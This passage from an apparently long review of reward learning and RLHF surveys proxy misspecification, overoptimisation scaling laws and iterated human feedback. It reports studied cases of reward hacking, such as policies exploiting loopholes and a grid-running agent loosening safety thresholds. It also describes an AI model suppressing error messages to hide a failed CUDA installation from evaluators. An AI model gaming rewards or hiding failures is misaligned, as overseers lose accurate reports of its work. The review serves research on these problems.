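The person must also choose the right attributes for the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on raising it a little. In the recommender example, it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value, so it starts at 0.5 for A and B and 0.07 for C and D. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes and values them as the true utility does, then any gain in the proxy that an efficient system makes close to the current state is also a gain in utility (Theorem 3). A + B is therefore a good proxy at the start, but it becomes a bad one after (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four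 sensitivities are 0.1.

The person has to replace each proxy before the system leaves the region where this guarantee holds. If the system moves slowly enough between interventions, the person can use a series of such proxies to improve utility at every step (Proposition 4).

However, the improvement may stop before reaching the best state. Suppose the site is at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where utility is 17.5, and the proxy can include only two attributes. A, B and C are equally sensitive. Whichever two of them the person chooses, the system may take resources from the third instead of from D, so the guarantee no longer applies.

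The person could get further if the system also held every unmentioned attribute constant. The best strategy is then to pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. With A and D in the proxy, both settle at 6.40 and utility rises to 18.8. Pairing A with B and then C with D brings all four to 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this strategy always converges to a best feasible state (Proposition 5), but they acknowledge that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

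### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee of steady improvement in Proposition 4 needs all of the following:

1. The person sees the state of the world, including the attributes outside the proxy.
2. The person knows which attributes matter most now. At (7, 7, 1, 1), someone who still thought that revenue mattered most would keep the wrong proxy.
3. The person can replace the proxy with one that contains those attributes.
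4. The system wastes nothing.
5. The system changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the site went from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) between two interventions, the person would never see the state with utility 20.
6. The system does not resist correction.

The model also has only one person, who knows their own utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality, uncertainty about preferences and disagreement between people to future work.

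Neth points out a tension in the first three requirements, since people who could measure every attribute and how much it matters would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious problem for something like community well-being, which may be impossible to measure, but less so in the cases reward learning is meant for, where people can at least recognise a good result.

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, in which the person only notices whether things are getting better or worse, stops the system when they get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. In the recommender example, this would stop the system just after 20. But the effects of a proxy can be delayed, and other events can raise or lower utility at the same time. The person who believes that C and D are still 7 would be wrong even about whether things are getting better or worse.

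### Small errors and large losses

A reward can also be wrong without leaving anything out. The damage an error does depends on which outcomes it affects as well as on its size. If a proxy is within 0.1 of the true value of every outcome, choosing the outcome with the highest proxy score loses at most 0.2 in true value. In the worst case, the proxy scores the chosen outcome 0.1 too high and the best outcome 0.1 too low.

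A reward model that is accurate on most of its training data offers no such protection, because it may be badly wrong about a few outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction that has two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If a proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash 1.0, it is 75% accurate, yet a system that optimises it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single wrong score could still lead the system to cause a crash.

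The result is worse in a continuous world. Some proxy will pass the test and still lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst outcome, no matter how small the permitted errors are or how rarely the proxy may exceed them. Online feedback could correct that proxy only after the worst outcome had happened once.

Cross and colleagues also prove that including every attribute in the proxy is not enough if the weights are wrong. A restaurant's proxy might include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the system could still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the recommender example, if the proxy includes all four attributes but weights A and B ten times as heavily as C and D, the system ends at (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is 15.5, still below the starting value.

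These proofs show that bad proxies exist but don't establish how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say the catastrophic proxy in their continuous case is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study how a system that learns from human feedback could easily mistake a means for an end. People often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream to be healthy, and a system could wrongly infer that they love vegetables.

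Their example has three states. The common state is worth 0, and the system has only a small chance of leaving it at each step. It then enters an intermediate state worth −1, where it can either stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount. After the goal, it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. The best policy always moves on to the goal, and gets an average reward of 0.97 per step.

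Now suppose the reward model gives the intermediate state a score of 2 instead of −1. According to the reward model, staying there earns 2 per step and moving on earns 1 per step. The policy therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The error of 3 is small compared with the goal's reward of 100 but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy can earn.

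Learning from comparisons can produce a much larger error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus those they expect to follow. If the designers fit a standard reward model to unlimited comparisons of single steps, each state's score reflects its long-run value instead of its immediate reward. In the example, the scores are about 0 for the common state, 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal. The evaluators correctly prefer moving on to the goal over staying in the intermediate state, and the scores rank these options the same way. But the policy gets a higher total score by staying, because it collects 97 at every step, whereas after collecting 99 once at the goal it has to spend about 100 steps in the common state.

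Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example. They expect similar failures wherever the most valuable states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a policy trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of completing the level.

Errors can also do harm by slowing training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses the case where a reward function gives a bad output a mediocre score. The policy may concentrate on that output, and its samples then all earn nearly the same reward, which gives it little to learn from. A policy that rarely produced the best output at the start can take arbitrarily long to reach it.

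### How much people would have to specify in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and a system capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it has. Such a system could do great damage by pursuing an arbitrary objective, whereas an untrained policy is useless but mostly harmless. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main result has the form

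bits of information needed ≥ (1/p) × D(v, w)

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *w* is the average result of optimising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. D(v, w) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *w*. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages. If *p* is small, people must specify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

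If *v* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so evaluators would have to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons if comparisons were the only source of information. Marklund and colleagues expect far higher numbers in practice. They suggest that for a coding agent that runs software for a company, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

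The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a severe restriction because reward models generalise between similar outputs. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits would still be enormous. However, their argument assumes that a group is as hard to attain as a single outcome in it. If a group were as broad as "the job gets done and nobody is hurt", a capable system could probably attain it in most environments, and the bound would be much lower.

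They also prove that a weaker optimiser can do better. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, there is a reward and a limit on optimisation that together beat the best untrained policy. The limit has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training, but the theorem doesn't show how to find how strong the limit should be.

The result applies only to a reward that people set before the system learns about its environment and don't change afterwards. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A person who noticed this could change the reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the reward should work better than keeping it fixed, but they leave open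 when updating would prevent catastrophe.

### A guarantee for repairing the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves a more positive result for rewards that people correct over many rounds. The method starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, evaluators usually compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. When those comparisons would provide too little information, one version of the method chooses a more informative pair of policies.

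For this version, they bound the regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over all rounds. The bound grows roughly in proportion to √T over T rounds, so the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. A hundred times as many rounds would reduce it to about a tenth. The proof requires the true reward for a whole run to be a weighted sum of known features, and evaluators' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to that reward.

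Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the simpler version they used in their experiments, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy. If a round of correction leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee requires error-free preferences over every pair of behaviours that the two policies can produce, and a corrected reward that agrees with all of those preferences.

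Both guarantees assume that evaluators' preferences track the true reward. An evaluator who sees only A and B on the recommender site would prefer (7, 7, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 5, 5), so the method would learn a correction that favours the worse state.

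## Does repeated correction work when people can see the flaw?

Repeated correction has mostly worked well in video games and simulated robots. These are good places to test it because evaluators can watch the behaviour on a screen, and researchers can hide the official score during training and use it afterwards to check what the policy learned. Repeated correction has also improved language models, although much of the evidence about repeated rounds comes from experiments in which a program replaced the human evaluators.

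### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip and 800 to teach another to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they trained a policy for the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. These tasks had no official score, so the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching.

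In their other experiments, they hid the official reward and relied mainly on contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. After 700 comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The policy for Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, however, the same algorithm learned a better policy from human feedback than from the game's own score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas the evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Each task had only one run with human feedback, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

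The researchers also tried a simulated evaluator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher official reward. On most of the Atari games, feedback from people worked about as well as the program's feedback or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the program.

### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also trained policies using only comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had learned only part of the objective from the early comparisons, and it received no later comparisons that included these rallies.

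Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the frozen-reward-model experiment that Leike and colleagues later cited. They trained policies for nine Atari games, using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game, then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new policy on it. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose.

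In the experiments, reward hacking persisted only when feedback had stopped. While feedback continued, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Evaluators could penalise a loophole once the policy used it often enough for it to appear in the clips.

Leike and colleagues base their case for online feedback on these experiments. Online feedback lets people close loopholes and keeps the reward model learning from situations the policy currently visits. They add that the system should ideally help decide when it needs feedback, for example by asking when it is uncertain, because otherwise it could be too expensive to get relevant feedback in time.

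These results came from simulated evaluators. When Ibarz and colleagues used contractors instead, the policies did about as well in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. Tests with artificial mistakes showed that mistakes at this rate seriously harm performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

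The contractors had also taught an objective that differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the score does not penalise, and the policy became passive. Avoiding death might be a reasonable goal, but presumably nobody wanted a player that drops the ball on purpose. The researchers treat this as a mismatch between the contractors' reward and the game's, but dropping the ball also looks like reward hacking that online feedback failed to remove, even though the ball was in plain view.

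### Language models with human evaluators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts on the website Reddit. Paid evaluators preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

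Fresh feedback is of little use if evaluators are judging the wrong thing. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, which collected judgements online, evaluators approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore avoided a continuous stream of feedback. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the evaluators carefully and gave them regular feedback. Their evaluators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues changed the schedule and supervised evaluators more closely at the same time, so the result doesn't show which helped.

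In the same project, researchers measured overoptimisation by training several policies against an early reward model, each with a KL penalty of a different strength, and asking human evaluators to compare the summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved with a little training but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

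Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data contained too few good answers. To address this, they collected feedback in repeated rounds. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the best policies so far, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old data and trained new reward models and policies.

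A controlled experiment tested whether the fresh data helped because it was fresh or only because there was more of it. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from models not yet trained against a reward model. The other learned from the same number, split equally between answers from those models, answers a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. Both runs used the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

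This is some of the best evidence that repeated correction works with real evaluators. However, crowdworkers supplied both the training data and the final judgments, so a flaw they generally overlook would not have counted against either policy. Their ratings also didn't match the reward model's predictions of how much the policies had improved. Predicting their choices became harder as the answers got better. The final reward model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices on the original data, but only 67% on answers from the trained policies.

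Earlier in the project, many policies had an obvious flaw. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected feedback, since in conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two answers. The data showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a difficult request, and a simple refusal could score very well. More such comparisons would have had the same gap. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer in future. The correction came from people who understood how the training worked and could change what crowdworkers were asked.

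### How overoptimisation grows

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes more human judgements than most projects can collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human evaluators with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

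Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, so that *d* measures how far the policy has moved. If the true score *R* starts at zero, it follows one of two curves:

Best of *n* samples: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

In the first method, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The number α describes the early improvement, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The researchers worked out the first formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

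Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.72 and falls back to zero when *d* reaches 7.39. If β is 0.25, the score peaks at 5.0 when *d* is 20.1. A more robust reward model therefore allows much more training before the results get worse. In the experiments, β fell as the reward models grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

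The KL penalty gave no such benefit. At a given distance from the starting point, the true score was about the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, show a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score.

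### Does each round help less?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of fresh feedback. Suppose the policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Continuing the example with α at 1, β at 0.5 and a total distance of 7.39:

| Rounds | Final true score | Gain from the extra round |
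|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 4.06 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 1.06 |

With four rounds, each round covers a distance of 1.85, which is short of the 2.72 at which the true score would peak. Every round raises the true score, but by less than the one before. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail once the rounds become too short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a simulated evaluator. In each round, the evaluator compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between the learned reward and the evaluator's own score narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

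Two design choices mattered most. The first was whether to keep using old comparisons. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds, as Ziegler and colleagues and Bai and colleagues had done, worked best. Using only the newest comparisons was worse, but still much better than stopping after one round. Fresh data therefore helped even when the amount of data did not increase, which agrees with the crowdworker experiment.

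The second was where to start the policy in each round. Resetting it to the original model gave the most reliable results, although it also discarded useful progress. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimised in an early round failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved. One reason is that its outputs had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from.

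Combining reward models from different rounds, for example by averaging their scores, was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but it helped more when they were larger.

Collecting many more comparisons of the starting model's outputs is a poor substitute for fresh ones, judging by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, in a simplified model, that the possible improvement grows roughly as

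√min(ln M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. If *K* is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* and raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a simulated evaluator. All the answers came from the starting model, and the proof assumes that researchers choose the pairs without any information about their quality. It therefore doesn't show how much online feedback could add.

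### Repairing a reward that people wrote

Repeated feedback can also correct a hand-written reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks whose rewards have known loopholes. In one, a policy controls some of the cars on a motorway and earns reward for high average speed. It learns to block the slip road so that other vehicles cannot join. The other tasks involve pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and watering tomatoes.

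When a comparison contradicts the written reward, the method can raise the score of the preferred behaviour or lower that of the rejected one. It favours lowering, on the assumption that most loopholes come from rewards that are too generous. Within the number of comparisons allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. Some of the alternatives got worse as they received more comparisons, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. In the insulin task, though, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

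ITERS, which Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues proposed in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), uses more detailed feedback than preferences. After each round of training, the user looks at examples of the policy's behaviour, marks the undesirable ones and can explain what is wrong with them. The system uses the explanation to generate more examples of the same flaw, so the user has to label only a few. The method corrected misspecified rewards in three test environments.

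### A flaw must occur before anyone can correct it

A rare flaw may not appear in the sample that evaluators see. If a policy produces a flaw once in 10,000 outputs, evaluators who compare 1,000 pairs of outputs have only an 18% chance of seeing it. At the same rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers would show the flaw about 100 times.

Most systems do little to search for such cases. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), online RLHF usually relies on the language model's randomness to produce new kinds of output. But training tends to reduce that randomness. Bai and colleagues worried that this would make their new data less diverse, and partly addressed it by collecting answers from several versions of the policy at once.

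Leike and colleagues suggest asking people about hypothetical situations before they occur. A system that plans ahead could then reject a harmful action without ever trying it. They acknowledge that realistic videos of unfamiliar situations might be hard to generate or might miss important details, and suggest that descriptions in words may be more practical.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply a similar idea to written rewards. Designers usually revise a reward after they come across an unusual environment where it produces bad behaviour. Assisted reward design looks for these environments during development. The robot treats the current reward as uncertain, as in inverse reward design, and proposes environments where that reward might be wrong. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this improved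 the car's behaviour in new environments faster. The method can only propose environments that its simulator can represent, so a simulator without vases would never reveal that the robot breaks them. For language models, researchers have also automated the search for errors in the reward model itself.

### Which studies used real evaluators

Much of this evidence comes from simulated evaluators, which could not be wrong about the objective because the researchers defined it as whatever the evaluators rewarded.

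| Study | Who made the comparisons | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, main results | Contractors and researchers | Official reward, or watching the behaviour |
| Christiano and colleagues, feedback only at the start | Simulated evaluator | Official reward |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Mostly a simulated evaluator, contractors in some runs | Game score |
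| Stiennon and colleagues | Paid evaluators | Paid evaluators' preferences |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' preferences |
| Gao and colleagues | Large reward model | The same reward model |
| Wolf and colleagues | Large reward model | The same reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Large reward model | The same reward model |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Simulated evaluator with random errors | True reward |

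Cost is the main reason for these substitutes. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say in *RLHF Workflow* that online human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source projects, and they use a model trained on existing preference data instead. Experiments that repeat the loop with people tend to be short. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds on a single task, building towers in a virtual world. It started from 55,000 recorded interactions with people.

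Simulated evaluators are a fair way to study whether a reward model generalises and how it fails as the policy changes, and they let researchers repeat an experiment many times. But they cannot show whether a person would have noticed the flaw. In the insulin task, for example, each comparison covers two complete runs of 5,760 steps. The program compares them by adding up the rewards, whereas a doctor would have to read both records and work out which patient fared better. Adding random errors to the labels does not reproduce this difficulty, because people may all overlook the same thing.

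Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves measure the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Such a gap arises, for example, when evaluators reward a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object.

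## Why do people miss flaws?

An evaluator may miss a flaw because they can't see it, misunderstand how the world or the system works, or lack the time, skill or attention to find it. Each cause needs a different remedy. A second camera helps someone who can't see what a robot's hand is doing, but not someone who wrongly believes the floor is slippery.

### Flaws out of view

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that appeared to evaluators to be grasping an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More comparisons of the old videos would probably not have helped, because a real grasp and an apparent one would still have looked alike.

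A person who knows that part of the behaviour is hidden can try to allow for what they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses such an evaluator mathematically. The evaluator sees only a log and estimates the behaviour's value by averaging over the possibilities that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each seems. The reward model treats the resulting comparisons as judgements of what actually happened, so with unlimited comparisons it learns this estimate, the behaviour's apparent value. The policy is then trained to maximise apparent value instead of true value.

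In their main example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing the driver is worth 1. A working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. If the human evaluator dislikes this, a hidden failure might subtract 6 instead of 5. When the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or hid a failure. The evaluator's "suspicion" is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

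| Chance that CUDA installs | After the driver, the assistant | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
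| 10% | tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

In the third row, half of the attempts succeed, each worth 11 in total, and the other half leave a silent log. An evaluator with 50% suspicion values that log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The apparent value is therefore 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. The true value is only 3, because every silent log comes from a hidden failure. The policy learns to hide errors because hiding them looks better to the evaluator than showing them. With these numbers, the evaluator's suspicion would have to exceed 83% before showing errors looked better.

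Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much the evaluator overestimates each run of a policy, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and average this over all runs. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimate and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. The definition does not require the policy to intend to deceive.

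Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the assistant should stop after the driver. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion treats the silent log as a probable cover-up, so the policy that tries CUDA and shows the error messages looks best. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the evaluator underestimates this policy less than the reference policy, but this policy has a lower true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In the CUDA example, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas an attempt sometimes produces a visible success.

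They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever partial observation leads RLHF to the wrong policy. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and that no truly best policy also looks best. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation because the apparent value has also risen, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification because the true value has also fallen.

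### When feedback cannot settle the question

A developer might try to correct for this by telling the learning system what evaluators can see and what they infer from it. Lang and colleagues prove that even a perfect description may not be enough. Let *G* be the true values of all possible runs, and let *B* convert those values into the value the evaluator expects for each log. The feedback depends only on *B·G*. If some change *G′* to the values satisfies *B·G′* = 0, then *G* and *G + G′* produce exactly the same feedback, so the system cannot distinguish them however much feedback it receives. Lang and colleagues use "the ambiguity" to mean the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce.

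The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Both are really worth 10, but values of 100 with suppression and −80 without it also average 10, so they lead to the same answers. A system that learned those values would always suppress error messages.

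In another example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so the evaluator can't distinguish it from skipping NumPy. However, the same states also occur in runs that the evaluator can identify, and judgements of those runs determine the missing values.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these two examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong policy in all four. A reward model given the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the description of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. To use the correction, developers would have to find out what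 evaluators infer from each thing they see, which can vary from person to person.

### Wrong beliefs about the world

An evaluator can also see the whole behaviour and still misjudge what it would lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie on a map full of holes. The goal stayed the same throughout. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't correct their beliefs by watching what happened.

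The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a grassy or an icy landscape, and measured what they believed about it and how they would plan a route. They then told a random subset of participants that the ground was stable, and told the rest that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along an edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a planned route to new positions, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and forced a new plan. The researchers measured whether this feedback was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

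People who heard that the ground was slippery favoured routes suited to slippery ground. Their beliefs about slipping accounted for 0.46 standard deviations of this shift (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65), averaged over the two landscapes. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

The instructions also had an effect on feedback that the slipping ratings did not explain (0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice). Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground and did not recommend a route. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the total effect is more certain than the share that came from changing beliefs. Nearly all the participants had ties to one university, and real misunderstandings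 are usually subtler than being told that safe ground is dangerous.

If evaluators wrongly believe that stable ground is unsafe, a reward model built on the assumption that they know it is stable will learn that they like long detours. Online feedback may not correct the mistake. As Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person can keep stopping the system before it reaches the edge, and so never discover that the edge was safe. The opposite belief leads people to miss flaws, since someone who thinks that icy ground is firm will see nothing wrong with a route beside a hole. That error should be easier to correct, as long as someone sees the elf fall in.

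### Wrong beliefs about the system

Whether evaluators notice a flaw also depends on what they believe about the system's abilities. A car that steers perfectly should take a short road along a cliff, but one that sometimes swerves should take a longer road inland. An evaluator who watches a single successful drive along the cliff has to guess how the car will behave next time.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such guesses change people's preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair had one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving.

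People who saw the crashes preferred caution more strongly than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded 113 of the original 259 in quality checks, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The result is plausible but needs repeating with a larger sample.

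To find out how much harm evaluators' wrong beliefs do, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a system on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The system moved at random for a fixed share of its steps, and the simulated evaluators' assumption about that share could be right or wrong.

| Share of random moves assumed by evaluators | Average return when no moves are random | When 10% are | When 30% are | When 50% are |
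|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Evaluators with accurate beliefs about the system's control got the best result in three of the four columns. In the 10% column, those who assumed perfect control did better. When evaluators overestimated a clumsy system, it learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off.

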